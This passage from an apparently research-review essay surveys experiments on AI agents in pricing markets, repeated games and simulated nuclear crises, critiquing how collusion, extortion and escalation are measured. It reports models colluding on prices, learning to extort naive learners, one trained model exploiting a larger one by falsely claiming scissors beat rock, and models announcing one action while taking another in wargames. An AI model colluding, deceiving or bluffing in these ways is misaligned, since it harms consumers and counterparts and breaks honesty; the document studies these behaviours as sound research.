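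Their own test makes two copies of a running market and forces a price cut in one. Both copies use the same random numbers wherever the software allows it, so a difference between them is due to the cut. Of nine language models that set prices from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched 37 percent of it. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The models' written reasoning did not reliably predict their behaviour, since several wrote about price wars or retaliation but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

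Tran and Yu also trained a very small language model against different opponents. Against a copy of itself, it learned to add a fixed markup to its costs and ignore the other seller. Against an opponent that always copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but not to respond to price cuts. Against an opponent that frequently undercut the monopoly price, it learned to match the cuts.

The researchers then paired each trained model with its own copy. Pairs that had learned to keep prices high made 1.50 times the competitive profit, and pairs that had learned to match price cuts made 1.49 times. The two markets look the same to an outside observer, but a 10 percent cut paid off against the high-price models because they didn't respond, while against the matching models it lost money in four of the nine training runs. Even the matching models were a weak deterrent, since cuts of up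 to 5 percent still paid off.

The matching model could have done better with a price war, which would have stopped the opponent from undercutting for ten rounds, but it almost never tried one. Each training run produced only 5 to 23 price wars in roughly 40,000 responses to undercutting, too few to learn from. When the researchers forced a price war in one response out of ten, the model learned to start them on its own, though mostly in the same situations. Q-learning sellers, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed thirty times as much experience. Because an agent can't learn a threat it never tries, a failure to find deterrence may be due more to the training than to the incentives.

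(On the original Q-learning sellers, Tran and Yu reach the opposite verdict to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso and class them as punishers. The facts aren't in dispute. Both teams find that the rival responds strongly and that a one-round cut usually loses money. They differ in whether a threat must also defeat the best deviation, and for a claim about deterrence in general it has to.)

The threshold for δ implies that a threat of future losses should work less well on an impatient seller. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, report that language models with equal patience kept prices 22 percent above the competitive level, while unequal patience reduced this to 10 percent. Unequal access to data reduced it to 7 percent, and adding more competitors also broke up the collusion. The effect of patience is consistent with deterrence, but we can't tell from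 average prices whether any seller was deterred.

What the agents can observe may also matter. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where the cheaper one wins every customer. Language models that saw all past prices and chose a new price each round could keep prices high. Models that saw only a summary of their own profits, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. An agent that can't see its rival's prices will struggle to punish price cuts, which may explain the result, but the two set-ups differed in too many ways to isolate this cause.

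The same experiments show why punishment should not be inferred from high prices alone. A simple learning rule called UCB, which prefers options it has tried less often, learns only from its own profit. When two copies competed, prices stayed near the highest allowed, at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the maximum (1). Since UCB ignores the rival's prices, it can hardly have been enforcing an agreement.

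### Pricing software in real markets

There is much less evidence from software in use. Fish and colleagues mention that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. They also cite Adams and co-authors (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but software that better predicts what customers will pay would have the same effect, and firms with growing markups may be more likely to buy such software.

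Sales records show the prices firms charged, but not how their software would have responded to a price cut that never happened. Researchers can't copy a real market and force a price cut in one copy. But Calvano and colleagues point out that competition authorities could demand the software and test it in a simulation of the industry, which they couldn't do with human managers.

Such a simulation would also have to reproduce the ways agents can communicate. In most of the experiments above, agents could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues note that when the company Andon Labs gave language models other ways to communicate in a simulated business, the models used them to collude.

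### What a sufficient test would contain

A convincing test would start from copies of the same trained agents and force deviations of several sizes, because a threat that stops a 20 percent price cut may not stop a 5 percent cut. It would also compare the rival's response with how a seller who only maximises current profit would respond. Models that researchers run themselves suit this design best. When Tran and Yu compared two copies without any deviation, models they ran on their own machines gave identical answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls, while models they reached through OpenAI's interface matched in 23 to 45 percent.

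The experimenter would then look for the best deviation against a rival that is free to react. If the rival's strategy is stored in a small table, a computer can find that deviation exactly. If the rival is a neural network, the experimenter can freeze the network's weights and train a new agent to exploit it. If the new agent profits, the threat has failed. If it doesn't, the training may have missed a profitable deviation, so the experimenter should repeat it from different starting points and report how many attempts failed.

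Even when deviation is unprofitable, the agents may be holding back for some other reason. An experimenter could test this by letting one agent keep learning, with fresh random experimentation, against two versions of its rival. One version would punish a price cut as before, and the other would keep its usual price. If the agent starts to undercut only the version that doesn't punish, the threat of punishment was deterring it. If it undercuts both, it had never discovered that undercutting pays. If it undercuts neither, something else is keeping prices high, such as the bottlenecks in the electricity market.

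The version with the punishing rival is essential. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, proposed a training method that targets retaliation. Koulouris and Campajola describe it as penalising agents for changing their behaviour in response to past moves and adding artificial experience of price cuts that go unpunished. It reduced both collusion and retaliation. But the artificial experience would also teach that cutting pays to an agent that didn't know this, so a fall in prices after such training doesn't show that a threat had kept them high.

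Swapping partners tests whether deterrence holds when agents from different developers meet without having trained together, as happens in deployment. Two agents can deter each other through a convention that other agents have not learned. A firm whose software relied on such a convention could not count on it against a new competitor, at least until the two programs had learned from each other while setting real prices.

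## Extortion by agents that anticipate how others learn

The pricing and trading agents adapted to one another, but each treated its rivals as part of the market and did not choose moves to influence what they would learn next. An agent that does choose moves this way can teach its opponent to accept a bad deal without stating a threat, so a surrogate goal has no threat to redirect.

### A strategy that fixes the split

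Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. They called these strategies zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that equals zero in the proof.

With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects), call whatever a player averages above 1 its surplus. An extortionate strategy for player X enforces

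*s*<sub>X</sub> − 1 = χ(*s*<sub>Y</sub> − 1),

where *s* is a player's average score and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, X's surplus is always three times Y's. X only has to remember the previous round:

| Previous round | X's surplus minus 3 × Y's | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
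| Only Y cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

To set its probability of cooperating next, X takes its last move (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) and adds 1/26 of the value in the middle column. X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so over a long game these changes average zero. The middle column must therefore average zero too, which means that X's surplus is three times Y's. Y can influence how often each row comes up, but it can't change this relationship between the surpluses, even with a longer memory.

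Y still has a reason to cooperate. If it always defects, both players get 1. If it cooperates at random half the time, it gets 1.52 and X gets 2.56. If it always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and X gets 3.73, which is more than X would get from mutual cooperation. An opponent that adjusts its play to raise its own score therefore moves toward full cooperation, and each improvement it finds raises X's score by three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated such an opponent against an extortion factor of 5, and it ended up giving X the maximum score every time. They had no general proof of this, but in the simulations in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021), every adapting opponent also reached the same final state, even when it learned in large steps.

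There is a limit to how much X can extort. As χ grows, X's best score approaches 4.33 and Y's approaches 1, and in the limit Y gains nothing by cooperating. The most lopsided bargain between programs that read each other's code had the same limits, but here neither player needs to see the other's code.

Y could also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that X will settle for less. This can work only if X can still change its strategy. If X has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, Y only hurts itself. This kind of extortion therefore depends on commitment, like the threats discussed earlier. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, and the extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long and the people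 knew that their opponent was a computer. That fits the argument, since people gain little by punishing a program that can't change its strategy. An extortioner that is still learning is more vulnerable. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes "unbending" strategies, which hold out until such an opponent learns to play fairly.

### Learning to extort a learner

Press and Dyson found their strategies by algebra, but an agent can learn similar ones if its training accounts for how its opponent learns. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns. It began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

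An ordinary learner with strategy *x* facing an opponent with strategy *y* changes *x* to raise its expected score *J*(*x*, *y*), as if *y* were fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises

*J*(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*),

where Δ*y* is the opponent's next update, the small step that would most improve the opponent's own score. That step depends on *x*, so the agent takes account of what its behaviour will teach. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that independent learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting, whereas LOLA agents, to the researchers' surprise, rediscovered tit for tat. LOLA needs a model of the opponent's learning. Later methods, starting with *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), do without one and learn by trial and error over many of the opponent's updates.

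*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) studied what such agents do to naive learners, opponents that learn in the ordinary way. In the simplest experiment, a strategy was five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each row of the table above. The naive learner repeatedly adjusted these probabilities to raise its own score, and the learning-aware agent maximised its total score over the whole of that learning.

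The learning-aware agent learned to extort, even if it started out always defecting. If it begins to cooperate occasionally after its opponent has cooperated, its own reward falls slightly at first. But the opponent now gets more reward for cooperating, so the opponent's next update makes it cooperate more. An ordinary learner would take into account only the initial drop in its own reward. Meulemans and colleagues fitted Press and Dyson's formula to the strategies from 64 runs. The formula matched those strategies well, though not exactly, and fitted random strategies badly.

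They then replaced the five numbers with neural networks that remembered 20 consecutive games of ten rounds each, while naive opponents updated after every game. These agents seldom defected in the early games and exploited their opponents' cooperation in the later ones.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) showed that one small language model can extort another in this way. Both players were copies of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and each move was a single word or letter. The naive learner updated its parameters after every 20 rounds, and the shaper after every 100. Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other and scored 1 each per round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper scored 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.10. The shaper also had a summary of past play, but giving a naive learner such a summary did not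 produce this effect.

The opponent did worse here than a victim of Press and Dyson's extortion, who always gets at least the payoff from mutual defection. The opponent could have secured 1 per round by always defecting, so giving in was a mistake.

A newer experiment suggests how a shaper keeps its opponent making that mistake. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues trained a system called DUOS to find its own rule for changing strategy after each 20-round match, using only its own payoffs and experience. At first, DUOS and a naive learner each cooperated in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 percent. At those rates, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner earned at most about 0.63 per round, again less than it could have secured by defecting.

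Lee and colleagues then replayed the runs with DUOS using its final strategy in every match, and the learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. DUOS's advantage therefore came from changing its strategy as the learner changed. Whether it could keep this advantage for much longer than 50 matches is unknown.

### When extortioners meet

Two fixed extortioners gain no surplus from playing each other. If each enforces a factor of 3, each player's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion can help cooperation get started but can't be the outcome of evolution, because a successful strategy spreads and then mostly plays against itself.

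Agents that keep learning can escape the deadlock because each gains by cooperating more. With the figures above, an extortioner that switches to constant cooperation against another extortioner raises its score from 1 to 1.91. The same is true of its opponent, so both learn to cooperate more, and each then earns more than it would if it alone cooperated. When Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, both became cooperative.

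The result depends on whom the agents train with. In a pool of naive and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware ones came to cooperate with each other and continued to extort the naive ones. When the pool contained only learning-aware agents, they stayed in mutual defection. Naive learners change visibly from game to game, so an agent learns from them that rewarding cooperation produces more of it. Learning-aware agents update too slowly for their opponents to see this. In the neural-network version, three out of four opponents were naive, and cooperation again failed without the naive ones.

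Meulemans and colleagues also used this account to explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent that looks only a few updates ahead predicts an opponent still much like the real one, which is also trying to shape the agent's learning, and two such agents cooperate. An agent that looks 20 updates ahead predicts an opponent that has already given in. Two of these agents try to extort each other, and both score badly. Experimenters can change both the composition of the pool and the number of updates, and doing so had the predicted effects, so this is a mechanistic model rather than an analogy with human blackmail.

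In chicken, extortioners can do much more damage to each other. Lee and colleagues matched DUOS against agents from two older shaping methods, which had trained only against naive learners. Because those learners gave way, the agents had no chance to learn when to yield themselves. Neither they nor DUOS yielded, and they mostly crashed.

DUOS cooperates with copies of itself in 93.4 percent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. But when it trained against copies, each copy was rewarded for their average score, so this isn't evidence that mutual extortion alone leads self-interested agents to cooperate. A strategy that exploits others but cooperates with its own kind may be durable, though. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that extortionate strategies normally evolve into less coercive ones, but can persist if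 they recognise each other.

### Models that adapt within a conversation

In all these experiments, the victim learned by changing its parameters. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed during a conversation, but the model can still adapt to what it has read so far, which is called in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether in-context learning alone is enough to make an agent open to extortion. Their agents were small sequence models, networks that choose each move based on the whole game so far.

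They first trained an agent against opponents with random fixed strategies. It learned to identify what kind of opponent it faced within a 100-round game and to play the best response. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, using its adaptation within each game to push it into unfair cooperation. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

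All three steps also happened together when agents played half of their games against random fixed strategies and half against another learning agent. This setup needed no separate naive learners, because each agent itself learned quickly within a game and slowly across games.

Removing the fixed opponents from training led to mutual defection instead, because it left the agents no reason to learn to adapt. So did revealing at the start of each game which fixed strategy the opponent was using, or that it was another learner. An agent that knows this has no need to adapt during the game, so its opponent cannot shape how it adapts. Information about the opponent made cooperation possible in program games but prevented it here, so more transparency between AI systems is not a safe general remedy.

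The cooperation was also less reliable under a more standard training method, with some pairs of extortioners later returning to defection. An extortioner earned about 1.25 per round under the standard method but only about 0.9 under the researchers' own method, which is less than the 1 per round that each player earns from mutual cooperation.

### From small games to deployed models

Large language models don't necessarily respond to payoffs in the way extortion requires. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments in *The Memory Curse* (2026), where models answered without written reasoning, three models cooperated at least 99.9 percent of the time however much history they saw. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87 percent of the time with no history, 99 percent with a history length of one, and only 25 percent with the longest history. Extortion can't change the behavior of a model that cooperates whatever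 happens, but an opponent could exploit such a model simply by defecting.

The names of the moves can affect how language models play more than the payoffs do. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models nearly always cooperated when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even if the payoffs changed. When the moves were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two. Models also differ by developer. In the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative and did very badly among hostile opponents.

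Training on rewards can remove these habits. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by ordinary reinforcement learning. All became greedy, even in a prisoner's dilemma with neutral names for the moves. In the most complex of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages before each proposes how to divide some coins. Hidden rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values the coins ten times as much as the other.

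A seven-billion-parameter model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B steadily took a larger share, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted the claim. The experiment shows that a small trained agent can exploit a much larger model through conversation. However, it did so more by deception than by extortion, and the larger model wasn't learning from one game to the next.

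Piche and colleagues also adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment to language models. It adds a term to each update that favours actions good for the other player when the agent has recently done well, and actions bad for the other player when it has done badly. In effect, it trains the agent to reciprocate. The average scores per round in Trust-and-Split show how this changes an opponent's incentives:

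| Opponent's behaviour | Opponent's score against a cooperative agent | Opponent's score against an Advantage Alignment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 37.1 |

Against the cooperative agent, a greedy opponent scores slightly higher than a cooperative one and leaves the agent with only 17.5. Against the Advantage Alignment agent, greed lowers the opponent's score by about 7 points per round. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, as expected from those scores. The Advantage Alignment agent wasn't entirely fair, since it scored 44.9 in games where its cooperative partner scored 37.1.

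That is good evidence that training can protect a language model from one kind of exploitation in a game with free conversation. It is weaker evidence about developers' largest models. The successful runs all used one model family, and two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

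## Language models in simulated crises: pre-emption, threats and escalation

The players in Trust-and-Split could cheat each other out of coins, but they couldn't attack. Researchers have also set language models against each other in war games, and one experiment that made headlines in 2026 found nuclear use in 95 percent of its games. These games are harder to interpret than the pricing experiments because a language model has been trained on a lot of text about how states behave in a crisis and may reproduce that behavior, whereas a Q-learning seller starts with an empty table.

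The first of these simulations appeared in 2023 and 2024. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) had models re-enact the world wars. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and co-authors (2024) found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

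### Attack or do nothing

Maxim Chupilkin used a much simpler game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes for each agent, from best to worst, are attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The prompt mentions no countries and doesn't reveal what kind of opponent the agent faces.

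Every game stops after ten periods, but the agents are told this in only one version. Another version adds a third agent, and another lets the agents send public messages. Four models played 20 games of each version, with the same model on every side. The table shows how many games ended in war.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
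| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

An attack ends the game, so the prospect of retaliation can't deter anyone. The game tests pre-emption, which here means attacking for fear that waiting would give the opponent the chance to strike first. In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before the agents had learned anything about each other.

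An attacker loses the peace that would have followed. Suppose the payoffs used earlier (5 for attacking alone, 3 for peace, 1 for mutual attack and 0 for the victim) add up over the periods. Ten peaceful periods are worth 30, and an attack brings at most 5. An agent that expects peace to last if it survives the first period should attack only when it is more than 96 percent sure that its opponent is about to attack. If agents instead receive a single payoff based on how the game ends, the game is close to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and attacking is the better move.

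Chupilkin's prompt leaves open which reading is right. In one game GPT-5 wrote that attacking "strictly dominates" doing nothing, while Sonnet described an attack as giving up continuing good outcomes. The difference between 95 percent and zero may therefore come partly from how the models interpreted an ambiguous instruction rather than how much they trusted their opponents.

Chupilkin attributes the fall in wars when agents could send messages to signalling and reciprocity, but this result also needs a different explanation. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, yet first-period wars fell from 51 in the baseline to 33 with messages. Either knowing that they could communicate or the different prompt must have changed the agents' behaviour. War was rare after a peaceful first period in both versions, with one later war in 29 baseline games and one in 47 games with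 messages.

Part of the effect of the third agent arises simply because one more agent could attack. GPT-5 Mini's baseline war rate of 75 percent is what we would expect if each of two agents independently attacked half the time. Three such agents would start a war in 87.5 percent of games without being any more aggressive. The same calculation for all four models gives an average of 71 percent, so about six points of the 16-point increase in the war rate require no change in behaviour. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-agent game.

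When the agents knew that the game would last ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. Some of the models explained this by backward induction. Neither side has a reason to hold back in the last period, so both expect an attack then. That removes the reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the start.

This is the textbook argument for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't quite fit Chupilkin's rules, under which an attack ends the game and forfeits any later payoff. The argument works with the payoffs above, because attacking a peaceful opponent in the ninth period brings 5, while holding back brings 3 and then 1 from mutual attack in the tenth. But if attacking alone brought only 3.5, holding back would be worth more, even though the ranking of the payoffs would be the same. The models knew only the ranking, so if payoffs add up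 across periods, they couldn't have derived the conclusion from what they were told. They may have recognised the prisoner's dilemma and given its standard answer. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* describes something similar in its smallest model, which defected when it recognised the named game, not because of the payoffs.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

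In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a much richer simulation in which players can respond to threats. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne numbered them for his analysis, but the models saw only descriptions:

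| Level | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
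| 1000 | All-out nuclear attack |

Whoever chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

Payne measured bluffing by comparing each model's announcements with its actions. Claude did what it had announced in 84 percent of its low-level actions. At higher levels it usually went further than announced, in 70 percent of actions between 200 and 500 and 60 percent of those above 500. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time.

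The software also simulated accidents. Any action at level 125 or above had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one up to three rungs higher, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened in 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. In his prompts, Payne suggested that a model might tell its opponent about an accident, but none did. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen levels 725 and 950, and an accident raised each choice to all-out war. Since accidents could only raise an action's level, the outcomes were more violent than the models' choices.

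Deadlines reversed the results for Claude and GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight and Claude won only two of six. This is unlikely to be chance. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random over its twelve games, the probability that none fell among the four without a deadline would be one in 33.

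But the deadline may not have been the cause either, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, intelligence reports warned of an imminent nuclear attack and the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leadership, and the players read that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier runs of the first-strike scenario when the deadline wasn't enforced, which supports his interpretation, but those runs aren't among the 21 games. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline was the cause.

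### What the 95 percent measures

In Payne's paper, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of 21 games (95 percent), though this can mean no more than announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in the same number of games.

Some accounts of the experiment confuse these figures or misstate what they measure. A press release from King's College London, Payne's university, correctly gives 95 percent as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. The news site Common Dreams wrote that the models "decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios", but the figure is a share of games, and there were only seven scenarios. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives 95 percent as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, but in Payne's paper that happened in every game.

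The 95 percent figure for tactical use is the share of games in which either side reached level 450 in any turn. An average game contained more than 30 decisions, so the figure isn't the rate at which models chose a nuclear strike. Claude reached that level in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Accidents probably contributed to these figures, since Payne's totals for all-out nuclear war include the two that GPT-5.2 didn't choose. The only game without a tactical strike was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond level 125 in 40 turns.

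### Whether the threats deterred anyone

After 268 actions at level 125 or above, the opponent de-escalated in the next turn 25 percent of the time. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deter. After actual tactical strikes the figure was even lower, 18 percent in the main text and 4 out of 28, or 14 percent, in an appendix table. (In his online summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne gives the 25 percent figure for tactical strikes, but in the paper it covers all nuclear-level actions.)

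Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after other actions, so the 25 percent means little. If they did so 10 percent of the time, nuclear threats worked fairly well, but at 40 percent, the threats backfired.

De-escalation is also the wrong measure of deterrence, which succeeds when the opponent goes no further. Making an opponent retreat is compellence. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", of which 77 led the opponent to de-escalate. He treats the other 208 as failures, but they include cases where the opponent stayed at the same level, which is a success if the threat was meant to stop it from advancing.

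Under the rules of the game, a threatened player had little reason to back down. A side that chose a lower action than its opponent lost territory, and the opponent did not have to stop there. Even a perfectly credible threat could therefore fail.

This may also explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of all actions. Payne calls the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. But a model that conceded would have lost territory, the main measure of victory. In several scenarios, players were also told that backing down would lose them allies or invite challenges around the world. To show that models are unwilling to concede, an experimenter would need a game in which conceding is sometimes the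 best move.

Another rule encouraged nuclear use directly. The calculation of territory treated a threat against cities as a much weaker threat until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne introduced this rule to preserve the distinction between threatening and using nuclear weapons, but it also made the first tactical strike valuable to any side that wanted to threaten cities afterwards.

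The evidence on credibility is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and, in Payne's account, kept its word more often. Claude's threats led to de-escalation 29 percent of the time and GPT-5.2's 27 percent, but the gap should have been considerably larger if credibility mattered much.

Payne also reports that high credibility on both sides accelerated conflict. This rests on the games that models played against themselves, one per model:

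| Players | Credibility | First nuclear-level turn | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High on both sides | 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High on both sides | 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low on both sides | 1 | 9 turns |

The two pairs with high credibility played the shortest and longest games, and the pair with low credibility went nuclear first. Claude and GPT-5.2 also played these games in different scenarios. Three games can't support a general claim about credibility in either direction.

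Some of the reasoning that Payne counts as evidence for theories of war came from his own scenarios. He reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models argued that they had to act before a window of opportunity closed. But when Claude gave this reason, it cited the scenario, which "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Players in the role of the declining power argued that they couldn't risk looking weak, but they had read in the scenario that looking weak would speed up their decline. Gemini described its own style as "intuitive with bravado", which Payne connects with Schelling's idea that seeming irrational can be an advantage, but this description repeats the profile of the leader Gemini was playing.

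Payne's reply to this kind of objection is that each model played both countries, and that models given the same text behaved very differently. In the scenario about a threatened alliance, for instance, GPT-5.2 playing itself never went above level 125, while Claude and Gemini reached 850. This is good evidence that models differ, but it doesn't show that the arguments they share originated with the models.

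The best sign that the models responded to each other is their use of the record of past turns. In one game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff because GPT-5.2 had a history of threatening more than it did. GPT-5.2 then launched a nuclear campaign. An experimenter could test this directly by rewinding such a game, replacing the record with one in which GPT-5.2 had carried out its threats, and checking whether Gemini still dismissed the warnings.

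### The dispute over the source of escalation

Payne looks for the causes mainly in the models and how companies train them. He suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters like, gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that gives way when defeat is certain. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear policy and wargaming, blame the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders decide. This explanation is plausible,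 but neither Panda and Reddie nor Payne tested it.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation. In their games at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, AI players acted for Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The players at first set their own goals and avoided war, even when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

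League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's players had to choose from a list. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single fixed version of one model, to compare free moves with listed ones and self-chosen goals with assigned ones.

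With free moves, somebody has to decide what each move achieves. If a language model makes these decisions too, it can be another source of escalation. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) lists this among five ways wargames played by language models can go wrong, and argues that no such game should inform military planning without an auditable case that this is safe.

Leo Keay's simulations also suggest that the design matters. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, his article for the British defence institute RUSI, describes hundreds of runs of future conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Keay gave a model selected texts on doctrine, history and wargaming, and made it weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. A side usually used nuclear weapons only when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, and that use was usually limited. The most common endings were stalemates,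 pauses and bargaining under severe damage. Keay's results differ from Payne's, but so do his scenarios, source texts and procedure, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because each applies to a different comparison. A change of rules or goals can explain why a model escalates in one game but not in another. Differences in training can explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved differently in the same scenario. The way people write about nuclear war could explain a tendency that most models share, but comparing current models cannot test this, since all of them were probably trained on much the same books. A researcher could test it by further training one copy of an open model on accounts of crises that ended peacefully and another on the standard works about deterrence, then having both play the same games.

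### When models replay history

In League and Dawson's series of Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of earlier events in the game. The players were evidently copying the historical record, because players responding to their situation would have invaded in some games and not in others.

League and Dawson compare this to work by researchers at MIT and Boston University, apparently *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which found that language models do worse on tasks when the usual conditions are changed. They propose starting with a faithful historical scenario and gradually changing it to find where a model stops reciting. They also expect a model to recite less if it receives more detail about the state of the game.

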